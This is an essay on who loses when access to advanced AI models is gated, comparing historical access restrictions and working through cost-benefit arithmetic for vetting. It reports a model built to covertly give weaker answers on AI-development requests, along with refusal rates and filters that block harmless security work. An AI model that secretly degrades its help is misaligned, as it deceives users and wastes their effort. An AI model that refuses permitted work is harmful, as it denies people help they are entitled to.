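In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mice. Onco mice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer. Cre-lox mice let researchers switch a chosen gene on or off in one type of tissue. DuPont imposed strict licence terms even on universities, including a claim to royalties from later discoveries. The US National Institutes of Health then negotiated agreements that gave academic researchers a free and simple licence for Cre-lox mice in 1998 and for Onco mice in 1999. The non-profit Jackson Laboratory supplied the mice.

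Researchers who work with an engineered mouse usually cite the article that first described it. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) used those citations to measure the agreements' effect. They followed 2,171 articles, 130 of which described mice covered by the agreements. Annual citations to those 130 articles rose by 30% relative to the others. The effect grew from 22% in the first few years to 43% later.

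Most of the growth came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had never cited a particular mouse before rose 38%, while the 13% rise among earlier users could have been due to chance. Aghion's lecture on the study, *Économie de la science* (2016), reports a 26% rise in research keywords that nobody had previously linked to the mouse, and no rise in those already linked to it. The licence terms had apparently excluded researchers with different questions.

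The tighter restriction seems to have done more damage. Before the agreements, researchers could often get Onco mice informally, but Cre-lox mice were hard to obtain. After the agreements, citations rose by 27% for Onco mice and 47% for Cre-lox mice. This comparison is rough because only 28 articles described Cre-lox mice. The overall effect is also uncertain. Allowing for a separate time trend in the affected group reduces the estimated immediate rise to about 15%, with extra growth of about 5% a year after that.

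In the published version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) found that researchers did not create fewer new engineered mice after the agreements, so opening a tool to everyone did not appear to discourage people from inventing the next one.

Restrictions on satellite images had a similar effect. Between 1985 and 1995 a private company ran Landsat, the US programme that has photographed the Earth from space since 1972. It charged $4,400 per image and prohibited buyers from sharing them. When the government took back the programme in 1995, the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could share images for free. A study of change in three places needs at least six images, so the minimum cost of its images fell from $26,400 to $15,000, or to nothing if a colleague already had them.

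Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, examined about 24,000 publications that used or mentioned Landsat. Clouds and technical faults had left some parts of the world with few clear images, so cheaper access should have helped research on those places less. The researchers therefore compared them with well-photographed areas. After 1995, the number of articles per area roughly tripled in the well-photographed areas relative to the others, and the chance that an area featured in any article in a given year rose by about half.

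Scientists at universities outside the world's top 50 and in poorer countries accounted for most of the growth. They also tended to study different places. Teams with no previous Landsat user introduced 3,982 new study locations, compared with 1,965 for teams that included one. This was partly because newcomers published more papers, but each of their papers was also 15% more likely to introduce a new location. The new locations outside the United States were on average 3,196 km from the scientists who studied them, and would have been 5,799 km from the earlier users. One Chinese team used the images to study a freshwater snail that spreads disease in Sichuan, a topic that earlier users might never have considered.

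The evidence on who benefited is weaker than the evidence on how much research increased. Science was growing quickly in China and other countries during the 1990s, and the maps of new authors and places don't fully separate that growth from the effect of cheaper images. Landsat and the mice also differed from today's restricted AI systems in that price and licence terms, rather than vetting, kept people out.

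### Vetting for dangerous pathogens

US rules on dangerous pathogens are a closer match, because they were meant to stop misuse. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, Congress tightened control over who could possess certain microbes and toxins. In 2010, Dias and colleagues looked for signs that the rules had harmed research on anthrax and Ebola, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules didn't cover, for comparison.

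*Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?*, a review of the effects of pathogen security rules, found no sign that a few approved institutions had taken over research on anthrax and Ebola. After 2002, more researchers published on the two pathogens, more organisations took part, and organisations collaborated more with each other. But by the review's figures, each research dollar produced fewer papers.

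| Subject of research | Papers per $1 million before the rules | Papers per $1 million after | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not covered) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Cost per paper also rose for *Klebsiella*, which the rules didn't cover, so they can't have caused the whole increase. After allowing for that, anthrax papers became nearly four times as expensive and Ebola papers about one and a half times. Some of this was probably due to security requirements, and some to the surge in government funding after the attacks, which paid for new laboratories and presumably for some weaker projects.

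The extra grants make it hard to conclude that vetting didn't concentrate the field, because without them small laboratories might have left, unable to afford compliance. There were also warning signs among researchers. Authors entered and left research on the two pathogens faster than they did for *Klebsiella*. American scientists also wrote fewer papers with foreign colleagues on anthrax topics that did not require dangerous bacteria, though foreign collaboration on Ebola grew.

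AI developers offer some help with costs, such as free credits, but nothing on the scale of the biodefence budget. A small security firm that must pass vetting to use a powerful AI system is therefore in a worse position than an anthrax laboratory was in 2003.

### What happened when programmers lost an AI model?

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 31 March 2023 and allowed it back on 28 April. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues point out in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that regulators gave no warning and were not responding to the chatbot's economic effects. The ban is therefore the likely cause of differences between Italy and its neighbours during that period.

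The first estimate comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which followed more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Italian users' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after Italy's ChatGPT ban and then recovered.

That result did not hold up in Kreitmeir and Raschky's (2024) *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which replaced it with a study of more than 36,000 users over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Experienced programmers showed no general loss of productivity, though they resolved slightly fewer routine problems. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on a given day just after the ban. The economists suggest that beginners had been wasting time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

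*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and found that losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output by 6.4% and their use of programming languages new to them by 8.4%. The study compared Italian programmers with French and Portuguese ones, 88,022 people in all, from eight weeks before Italy's four-week ban until four weeks after it. When access returned, activities such as reviewing other people's code increased by 9.6%. Beginners in the study gained the most output from ChatGPT.

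The two studies reach different conclusions about beginners, perhaps partly because they differ in length. Four days is long enough to notice the loss of a distracting tool, but software projects take weeks of design, testing and correction. The longer study is the better guide to what a lasting restriction on access might do. Even so, it measured the loss of one chatbot in a country where programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard, or bypass the block with a virtual private network. The models of 2023 were also far weaker than today's.

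The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 was closer to a modern access restriction, because users fell back from a stronger model to a weaker one. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. Hua identified which models they had used from the model name that Claude's coding tool can add to a programmer's work.

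The outcome was the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) accepted within seven days. That share was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable than during the suspension, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true effect could have been zero. Fable had scored 10.8 points higher than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability. The former Fable users didn't slow down during the suspension. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after access returned.

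Hua's measure could easily miss an improvement. About 93% of the Fable users' pull requests were already accepted before the release, which left room for a rise of only seven points. In a sample of 2,019 requests, authors had merged 95% of the accepted ones themselves, usually without anyone else's approval. Better code would not raise the acceptance rate if its author would have accepted the worse version too. Three days is also a short time to learn what a new model can do.

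The study is still evidence about everyday programming. If these people had depended heavily on Fable, they would presumably have finished less work without it. After it came back, only 27% of their pull requests named it, down from 82% before the suspension. Cost may have influenced that choice, because Anthropic limited how much subscribers could use Fable and then began charging for it separately. The study isn't evidence about authorised hacking or virology, where the difference between an approved and an unapproved user is much larger.

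### The arithmetic of a lasting lead

Two hypothetical security teams each start out repairing 100 serious flaws a month. One has access to a restricted model and increases its output by 3% a month, while the other uses public tools and increases its output by 2%. After a year, the first team repairs about 143 flaws a month (100 × 1.03¹²) and the second about 127 (100 × 1.02¹²), a lead of 12%.

If insiders improve at a monthly rate g and outsiders at a rate h, the insiders' output after t months is ((1 + g)/(1 + h))ᵗ times the outsiders' output. A gap of one percentage point a month compounds to a lead of about 42% after three years and 80% after five.

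Whether insiders' lead keeps growing depends on how restricted access affects outsiders. If every new model reaches outsiders three months late but helps them as much as it helped insiders, they are always three months behind. With growth of 3% a month, their disadvantage stays at about 9% (1.03³ ≈ 1.09).

| Hypothetical case | Insiders' lead after 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders grow 3% a month, outsiders 2% | 12% | 42% |
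| The same, but outsiders get the tools after 6 months and then also grow 3% | 6% | 6% |
| The same as the first case, but outsiders grow 2.5% because they benefit from insiders' work | 6% | 19% |
| Outsiders always 3 months behind, everyone grows 3% | 9% | 9% |
| Outsiders always 3 months behind, everyone grows 10% | 33% | 33% |
| A single gain of 10% for insiders, with no further growth | 10% | 10% |

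The table shows why the four conditions matter. A larger gap between gated and open tools raises g relative to h, and a longer delay gives that difference more time to widen insiders' lead. Gains that don't compound leave insiders with a fixed advantage, and benefits that reach outsiders raise h.

A delay in access does more harm if AI speeds up progress in a field. Being three months behind means a 9% disadvantage when everyone improves by 3% a month, but a 33% disadvantage when everyone improves by 10% a month.

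### How large is the gap, and how long does it last?

For most work, the current gap between what approved and unapproved users can do is small. Fable 5.2, which doesn't require approval, scores nearly the same on scientific research tasks as Mythos 5.2, which does. Unapproved users also had a fairly short wait for such abilities. Even with the June suspension, they could rely on Fable 5 about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

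Security professionals who work alone waited longer for access than organisations did. Anthropic gave organisations access in April, and by November individuals could apply to use the current Mythos model for defensive tasks. Independent testers who want to carry out authorised attacks are still waiting.

Open-weight models limit how far these users can fall behind, since no developer can withhold a model that people have already downloaded. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, where access rules are strictest. The research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October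 2026).

If teams improved by 3% a month, as in the hypothetical example, these lags would put outsiders about 9% behind in general work and about 21% behind in security. The calculation is only illustrative, because being six months behind on a benchmark doesn't necessarily make a team six months less productive. Raschka's figure leaves out models that the public can't use, so the gap to the strongest restricted models may be larger.

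The June suspension gave some idea of how quickly people switch models. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hundreds of models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's release to 17.6% two weeks later. Over the same period, the share of GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai rose to 6.7%. The post says they started from zero, although its daily figures imply a starting share of about 1.3%.

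The suspension may not have caused that shift, because Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 four days after Fable went offline, and a cheap new model might have attracted users anyway. But the figures show that outsiders had alternatives. The post also reports that GLM-5.2 did better than Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, when the security company Semgrep tested how well they found flaws.

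Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, distinguishes between whether a model is available and whether people can use it. Meta's Llama 3 405B was free to download, for example, but many researchers lacked the computing power to run it. Hosting services run such models for a fee, but a volunteer or a researcher in a poor country may be unable to afford it. A task can be expensive even when the price per token is low, because some models use more tokens than others. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, GLM-5.2 used about 42,000 tokens on a task that GPT-5.5 completed with 16,000.

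So the first two conditions are only partly met. Outsiders have good substitutes for general work and acceptable ones for much security work, as long as other companies keep releasing them. That could change if Chinese developers stopped publishing their models or if governments restricted the use of those models.

### Do the gains compound?

A better model gives a team a lasting advantage only if this month's extra work makes next month's work more productive. For example, programmers who write code faster might use the spare time to build better tools for themselves. Much of the gain seems to disappear before it can make later work more productive.

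Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied the GitHub activity and AI use of more than 100,000 programmers. Successive generations of AI tools, ending with autonomous agents, raised the number of code changes by a cumulative 180%. The number of projects rose by 50% and finished releases by only 30%. One explanation is that people still have to decide what to build, check it and agree to publish it, and AI had sped up those steps much less.

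If the same pattern held for a gated model, a 12% advantage in code written would shrink to about 2% in software released (12 × 30/180). That ratio could change as agents take over more of the checking.

Advantages from access are more likely to compound in security research. An approved team earns public credit that helps it qualify for more access, and it also learns which methods work with the new models. An unapproved team has to wait until someone publishes those methods.

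AI research is the most worrying case because it produces better AI models, which can then do more research. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it disclosed in the technical documentation that the model would covertly give weaker answers to requests about developing advanced AI, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After a day of protest, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the restriction visible (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, *Fortune*).

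Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that the restriction would increase the imbalance of power, because Anthropic could use its best model to build the next one while competitors would get deliberately weakened help. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the view that safety was an excuse for monopoly. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms.

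Howard describes a real route to concentration, and the 0.03% figure doesn't refute it. Very few people build advanced models, so a rule that blocked all of them might still affect only a tiny share of traffic. But the restriction would concentrate capability only if competitors couldn't get equally good help elsewhere. OpenAI and Google have strong models of their own, while an academic laboratory or a start-up would have to rely on a competing company's public model or an open-weight one.

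Making the restriction visible helps these researchers because they can turn to another model as soon as they are refused. If they instead receive a subtly bad answer, they may spend a week on an experiment that was never going to work, and may not learn why it failed.

### What outsiders gain from repaired software

Developers argue that limiting access can protect people who never get it, because approved defenders find flaws before attackers do and everyone who installs the repaired software benefits. In June, Anthropic reported that the first Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. It also forecast that other companies would soon have similar models, which would leave defenders limited time to prepare.

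The web browser Firefox shows how widely these benefits can spread. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites a report from Mozilla, which makes Firefox, that Mythos identified 271 bugs fixed in Firefox 150, 180 of them highly serious. A clinic that has never heard of Mythos gets the repairs when it updates Firefox. Mozilla holds the capability, but hundreds of millions of people get some of the benefit.

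Finding a flaw doesn't repair it, however. Someone has to confirm that it is real, work out how dangerous it is, write a correction and persuade the people who maintain the software to publish it. Pesoli and colleagues express the cost of each accepted repair as

(cost of generating reports + cost of checking them + cost of preparing repairs + cost of final review) ÷ number of genuine flaws.

Suppose a model produces 1,000 reports for $10,000 and 10% of them are genuine. Staff cost $100 an hour. They spend two hours checking each report, then five hours preparing a repair for each genuine one and three hours reviewing it. The total is $290,000 for 100 repairs, or $2,900 each. Making the model free would only reduce this to $2,800. But if a more accurate model raised the genuine share to 40%, the cost would fall to $1,325 per repair, because staff would waste less time on false alarms.

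This example supports both sides of the argument. It suggests that an outsider with a free but less accurate model could be at a serious disadvantage, since people's time costs far more than the model does. It also suggests that giving more users access could overwhelm the maintainers of free software with reports they have no time to check. Anthropic says checking, disclosing and fixing flaws is now the bottleneck.

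But some of the people denied access are the ones who would make the repairs. A volunteer maintainer who can't use the restricted model still has to deal with the reports that others produce with it. Giving maintainers access would increase the capacity for repairs as well as the number of reports.

Benefits also reach outsiders only when insiders work on software that outsiders use. Anthropic's preference for widely used software protects many people with few approvals, but it does little for software like a booking system that a local programmer wrote for three clinics. In the Landsat study, when access widened, newcomers went to places that earlier users had neglected, often because those places were near home. Outside security researchers may similarly know about software that no Glasswing partner would think to examine.

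Some outsiders will be slow to install security fixes. Once a fix is public, attackers can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. An organisation without technical staff may then be in more danger for a while than it was before anyone found the flaw.

### The debate over unequal access

In *Cut Off*, Leicht argues that access to the most advanced AI will soon be "scarce and selective", dividing the world into countries with and without it. When he wrote, Glasswing's selected partners had Mythos but the public did not, and he expected three pressures to keep access restricted.

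Security, limited computing power and politics can each lead to tighter restrictions on access. Developers want to prevent misuse and to stop competitors from training models on their output, which gives them a reason to check every customer more closely. Each new AI user also takes up expensive chips that someone else could have used, whereas a software company can supply another copy of a program at almost no cost. Once the US government controls access for security reasons, it may also use that control to win unrelated trade disputes.

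Leicht rejects the common reply that AI gets cheaper every year. He argues that competitors need this year's abilities, and that the price of those has been rising even as last year's get cheaper. Prices since then don't fit that pattern. Anthropic charges about a third as much per token for Mythos 5.2 as it did for the less capable Mythos Preview, though the saving per task could be smaller because a newer model may use more tokens.

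Leicht's forecast about selection has been more accurate. Governments and developers have built more checks since he wrote, and American organisations have repeatedly received access first. He also suggested that enthusiastic consumers and small companies might never get more than limited products, but an individual defender can now apply to use the latest Mythos. Leicht doesn't want the future he describes, so he proposes building more data centres, improving the world's defences so that fewer restrictions are necessary, and letting allied countries offer cheap energy to American data centres in return for guaranteed access.

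Price worries people as much as vetting does. When Anthropic announced that subscribers would soon have to pay separately for Fable 5, some users predicted a "permanent underclass" of people who could afford only weaker models. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a 'Permanent Underclass'* describes a subscriber on a $200-a-month plan who was using up the allowance at about 2% a minute. The article also suggests that a shortage of computing power was at least as important as safety in Anthropic's decision to limit Mythos. If so, Anthropic would have had to ration the model even without vetting, perhaps by charging more.

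Hua found that people doing ordinary programming kept working at the same pace after they lost access to the stronger model. People who fear a permanent underclass assume that small advantages grow without limit, and Hua's results give little support to that assumption for ordinary programming.

Tanya Verma worries about the opportunities that people without credentials lose, a harm that can occur even if insiders don't pull steadily ahead. A talented 17-year-old who can't use a model for a year may choose another career, and she won't appear in any comparison of approved and unapproved teams. The mouse and satellite studies make this concern more plausible, because the people who had been left out had different ideas from the people already inside. Neither study shows how many such people are deterred by restricted access to AI, particularly when they can use a nearly identical public model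 for most purposes.

Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, wrote that concentrating these abilities "fundamentally slows scientific and technological progress" and harms humanity overall, according to Goldman. He was responding to Fable's limits on AI research and mocked a model that would decline to help with AI for cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

The history of engineered mice supports Neyshabur's general point that restricting a tool can reduce the amount and variety of research. Restricting access to AI probably slows climate science only a little, but it may slow virology a lot, where researchers outside the approved programmes may have no equally capable substitute. His conclusion that the overall effect is harmful also requires a judgement about the attacks or epidemics that the restrictions might prevent, which citation counts can't measure.

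## Does a gate exclude more legitimate users than the alternatives would?

A gate excludes more legitimate users than open release does, but fewer than refusing a task for everyone or withholding the model entirely. People who agree on all the facts about a gate can therefore still disagree about whether it excludes anyone, because they compare it with different alternatives.

Suppose 100,000 legitimate users and 100 attackers want access to a model that can do a lot of harmless work and one risky task, such as writing exploits. A gate rejects 5% of the legitimate users and 80% of the attackers. For simplicity, assume everyone applies and nobody can get around a refusal.

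| Hypothetical policy | Legitimate users who can do the risky task | Legitimate users who can do other work | Attackers who can do the risky task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Gate around the risky task only | 95,000 | 100,000 | 20 |
| Gate around the whole model | 95,000 | 95,000 | 20 |
| Refuse the risky task for everyone | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Withhold the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

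### Compared with open release

Open release gives everyone access, so a gate can only reduce access. Wybitul acknowledges that even a perfect gate on previously open material would require legitimate users to spend time getting verified.

Openness may matter most to the people credentials exclude. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before, with a surge of contributors from Africa, Asia and Latin America. GitHub attributed the surge indirectly to open AI tools. The paper notes that few studies have measured the economic benefits of open-weight models.

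The case against releasing a model's weights is that the developer can't take them back. Users can cheaply retrain the model to remove its safeguards, and licence terms are hard to enforce. By contrast, a developer that finds its gate too strict can admit more people later. This difference is a good reason to start with a gate when nobody knows how much harm a model could do, although the delay harms the people turned away. Özcan and colleagues recommend opening advanced models only when there is credible evidence that developers can control the risks.

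### Compared with refusing everyone

If the developer would otherwise refuse a task for all users, a gate gives access to those who pass and leaves those who fail no worse off. Wybitul calls this a strict improvement for legitimate users, who can accept the refusal as before or get verified.

This comparison fits much of today's security work. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's public models block most cyber work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the filters also include a "safety margin" that deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless.

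When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The rate can be much higher for particular kinds of work. In the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, models from 2024 never refused help with reading system logs, but refused 34.3% of requests about analysing malware and 43.8% of requests about closing weak points in a system.

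Anthropic warns that approved users may still be refused help with permitted work, so the 95,000 in the table is too optimistic.

A gate could also make things worse for people outside it, because a developer has less reason to refine its public filters if its professional customers can get access another way. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. The filter it added in June, after Amazon's researchers found a bypass, flagged harmless coding requests more often. But with Fable 5.1, Anthropic began letting anyone look for software flaws, though not write exploits for them, so a defender who had failed the gate a month earlier could now do part of the blocked work without a credential.

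Developers can combine a gate with general refusal. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous biology, recommends refusing one class of content to nearly everyone, giving another to verified scientists under institutional oversight, and leaving the rest open. Even verified scientists could face limits on the most dangerous pathogens.

### Compared with withholding the model

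When a developer would otherwise release nothing, everyone it admits gains access. If Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview to itself, the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing would have had no access. Organisations that were left out would have had no access either way, though they may have fallen behind competitors that got in.

The gain from a gate lasts only until the developer would have released the model anyway, but even a short head start may be valuable if defenders use it to fix flaws before attackers find them.

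General refusal is also an alternative to withholding a model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because waiting for better filters would have delayed it for everyone by weeks or months. Physicists and programmers got the model sooner as a result, though biologists got little from that launch.

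A gate should be compared with what the developer would have done without it. Developers have an interest in choosing a more flattering comparison, such as a model that nobody can use, which makes any gate look generous. For exploit writing and professional virology, the most realistic alternative seems to be refusing everyone, because Anthropic already blocks both on Fable for people without approval. For ordinary programming, the realistic alternative is selling to anyone, so an identity check on a whole model takes access away from everyone who fails it.

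### How many legitimate users for each attacker?

In the hypothetical case, the gate rejects 5,000 legitimate users and 80 attackers. Attackers make up only 1.6% of the people rejected, even though the gate is 16 times as likely to reject an attacker as a legitimate user.

The ratio is high because there are 1,000 legitimate users for every attacker. A gate that wrongly rejects a small share of legitimate users therefore turns away far more of them than it stops attackers, even if it stops most attackers. If there were 10,000 attackers instead of 100, the same gate would stop 8,000 of them and turn away fewer than one legitimate user per attacker stopped.

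If N legitimate users and M attackers apply, and the gate rejects a share r of the legitimate users and a share s of the attackers, it rejects rN/(sM) legitimate users per attacker. If a share k of the rejected attackers switch to an equally good tool, the gate stops only sM(1 − k) attackers.

| Hypothetical rejection rate for legitimate users | Legitimate users turned away | Per attacker stopped | Per attacker stopped if half of those rejected switch to an open-weight model |
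|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 62.5 | 125 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 12.5 | 25 |

Without any switching, the gate would turn away one legitimate user per attacker if it rejected just 0.08% of legitimate users. The best complete identity check in the US government's study rejected about 10%, and an AI gate may add further vetting.

How many attackers would switch to another model depends on the task. A gate around the work in Amazon's report would stop almost nobody, because Anthropic found that even Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could find the same flaws and demonstrate the same attack. A gate might do more to restrict the hardest exploits, since open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

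Attackers can also choose a method that needs no advanced model, so one who can't get help with an exploit may buy a stolen password instead. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2025 report from the telecoms company Verizon in which attackers got in by abusing login credentials in 22% of breaches, exploiting software flaws in 20% and phishing in 16%.

Legitimate users who are turned away can also switch to another model, so they lose less. If an open-weight model were just as good for everyone, the gate would cause little harm and prevent little misuse. But switching is probably easier for attackers. Campbell and colleagues argue that defenders must follow their organisations' rules and will rely on models with safeguards, while attackers can use any model or remove its safeguards.

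### When is the gate worth it?

Let H be the average harm an attacker would do with the model and L the average loss to a legitimate user who is turned away. Compared with open release, the gate is worthwhile if

sM(1 − k)H > rNL.

A gate is justified only if, for each attacker it stops, the harm prevented exceeds the combined loss to the legitimate users it turns away.

Suppose being turned away costs a legitimate user $2,000 on average. If the gate rejects 5% of legitimate users and no rejected attackers switch, it is worthwhile if each attacker would have done more than $125,000 of harm (62.5 × $2,000). At a 1% rejection rate, the threshold falls to $25,000. If half the rejected attackers switch, both thresholds double.

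Applying also has a cost, even for people who pass. Wybitul puts commercial identity checks at under $2 per user, which adds at most about $2,500 per attacker stopped. The applicants' time costs much more. If each of the 100,000 legitimate users spends an hour worth $50 applying, that adds $62,500 per attacker stopped, 1.5 times the loss from wrongful rejections.

Compared with refusing everyone, the gate gives 95,000 legitimate users something worth $2,000 each and lets in 20 attackers. It is worthwhile if those attackers do an average of less than $9.5 million of harm each (95,000 × $2,000 ÷ 20). Leaving out the cost of applying, the best policy in this example is open release if attackers do less than $125,000 of harm on average, a gate if they do between $125,000 and $9.5 million, and refusing everyone if they do more.

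A very large possible harm can therefore justify a gate that turns away many innocent people. Suppose 79 of the 80 rejected attackers would have achieved nothing, but one would have caused $50 million in damage. The average damage is then $625,000 per attacker, five times the threshold. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its broad biology filters, saying that misuse could be catastrophic. If the possible harm is large enough, though, the same reasoning favours refusing everyone.

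The most dangerous attackers may be the best at getting past the gate. An intelligence service can set up a real company and hire people with genuine certificates, while an amateur may give up when asked for a passport. If a gate rejects 80 of 100 attackers but admits the 20 most capable, it could prevent very little harm. *BioTIER* lists shared credentials, spoofing and the difficulty of verifying intent among the obstacles to gating biology.

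Turning away a defender can also cause very large losses, which may fall on other people. After attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities free credits, technical help and access to its security programme, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders*. Staff used this support to check and repair their systems while the water kept running. If one of the 5,000 legitimate users turned away would have prevented a $50 million attack, that loss would cancel the benefit of stopping the one dangerous attacker.

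### The same error rate, unequally shared

The total number of wrongful rejections doesn't show how they are spread across groups. Suppose 90,000 of the legitimate users belong to group A and 10,000 to group B. If the gate rejects 3% of group A and 23% of group B, it turns away 2,700 people from A and 2,300 from B. The total is 5,000, the same as if it had rejected 5% of each group. The ratio is still 62.5 wrongful rejections per attacker, but someone in group B is nearly eight times as likely to be turned away as someone in group A.

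A lower overall rejection rate doesn't necessarily make the gate fairer. If the rate fell to 0.1% in group A and 9.1% in group B, the overall rate would be 1%. Both groups would be better off, but members of group B would now be 91 times as likely to be turned away as members of group A.

Using one value of L for everyone can hide another inequality. A tester at a large company may be able to ask a colleague with access, while a freelancer in a country with few approved firms may have no one to ask.

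### What nobody has published

Most of the numbers needed to do this calculation for a real programme are missing.

| What the calculation needs | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate applicants (N) | Participant counts for some programmes | The number who applied or gave up |
| Share wrongly rejected (r) | Error rates for some identity-check products; an admission from Anthropic that mistakes happen | The rate for any AI programme, overall or by group |
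| Attackers who apply (M) and the share rejected (s) | Nothing | Both |
| Share of rejected attackers who switch (k) | Tests of what alternative models can do | What rejected attackers actually did next |
| Harm per attacker (H) and loss per rejected user (L) | Individual attacks, repairs and complaints | An average for either |

Anthropic wrote in the July version of the Cyber Verification Program's rules that it expected "to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", but it didn't say how often. SiliconANGLE reported in August that OpenAI had built a benchmark of how often models refuse advanced security tasks. The benchmark helps show what people without approval lose, but not how many of them deserved approval.

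Developers may not know some of these numbers. Anthropic requires organisations in its cyber programme to allow data retention, with some exemptions, so it can look for misuse by people it has admitted. But it can't observe what rejected applicants would have done with the model. Rejected attackers and rejected defenders all submitted applications that looked doubtful, and Anthropic may never learn which were which unless the defenders come back with better evidence.

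## What happened when licensing barriers were lowered?

Lowering a licensing barrier usually brought more people into an occupation, but the public did not always get more service. After the US government stopped requiring a special permit to prescribe an addiction medicine, the number of prescribers rose by 27% in a year, while the number of patients rose by about 2%.

When a state relaxes a licensing requirement, researchers can see what newly eligible people do and learn which barriers mattered. If nobody new enters the field after the state drops a requirement, either that requirement wasn't the obstacle or another barrier also kept people out.

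### Licences that cross state lines

A barber who moves from one US state to another may have to repeat training or exams before working again. Iowa required 2,100 hours of barber training, while New York required fewer than 300, according to *Universal Recognition* (Bae and Timmons, 2023). A state with universal recognition gives its own licence to people who already hold one elsewhere.

The Washington Times (2019) called Arizona the first state to adopt universal licence recognition, which covered new residents who had held a similar licence elsewhere for at least a year. A few states had passed recognition laws earlier, but those required the old licence to be "substantially equivalent" to the new one. Arizona dropped that condition, and several states followed. By April 2023, 21 states had some form of universal recognition.

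Arizona had issued more than 8,000 licences this way by mid-2024, according to West Virginia University's Knee Center (2024). Some of these workers would presumably have qualified under the old procedure. Bae and Timmons estimated the reform's effect on employment by comparing people in licensed and unlicensed occupations, before and after recognition, in 18 states that adopted it and in places that did not. Employment rose by 0.98 percentage points among people in licensed occupations.

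The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, published a summary of the same research with two further results. Hourly wages fell, as one would expect if competition increased. Migration into the reforming states rose by 48.4% among people whose licences had been hardest to transfer, such as cosmetologists and electricians. Because few people move in any year, that is a rise of only 0.77 percentage points, from roughly 1.6% to 2.4%.

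Other studies are less consistent about wages and migration. *Licensed to Move* (Jain, 2026), an undergraduate thesis covering 24 states, found that employment rose by 0.8% and real wages by 3.3%, with no significant effect on migration. *Have license, will travel* (2022) compared neighbouring counties across state borders and found that recognition increased net migration into the reforming state's county by an average of 11 taxpayers and 22 dependants a year. These figures come from tax records that cover all movers, so they can't show how many held a licence.

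According to the Cato Institute summary, recognition raised employment "without sacrificing service quality", but the study measured jobs, pay and movement, not quality or prices. The claim about quality rests on the reasonable assumption that someone already trained and tested in one state will not do worse work in another.

Idaho, Montana and South Dakota began to recognise doctors' licences from every other state. In *Does Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition Improve Patient Access?*, Oh and Kleiner (2025) compared them with eight states that had joined the same interstate agreement on medical licensing in 2015 but did not recognise all out-of-state licences. The share of working-age people with a personal doctor or other regular provider rose by 6.0 percentage points, and the share who had missed seeing a doctor because of cost fell by 1.5 points. The cost result is less certain,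 because the change was not significant under one of the three statistical methods they tried.

The number of doctors living in the three states did not rise significantly, but more doctors worked across state lines, by travelling or seeing patients remotely. A rule that recognizes out-of-state licenses only for residents would exclude these doctors. Oh and Kleiner found no clear improvement in a second group of four states, three of which had such a rule, but this evidence is weak because there were only two states to compare them with.

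Oh and Kleiner also compared the three states that included doctors in universal recognition with Iowa, Utah and Wyoming, which adopted it but left doctors out. Access to care improved in the first group relative to the second, so the improvement probably came from recognising doctors' licences rather than from something else the reforming states had in common. Oh and Kleiner didn't measure the quality of care or what patients paid.

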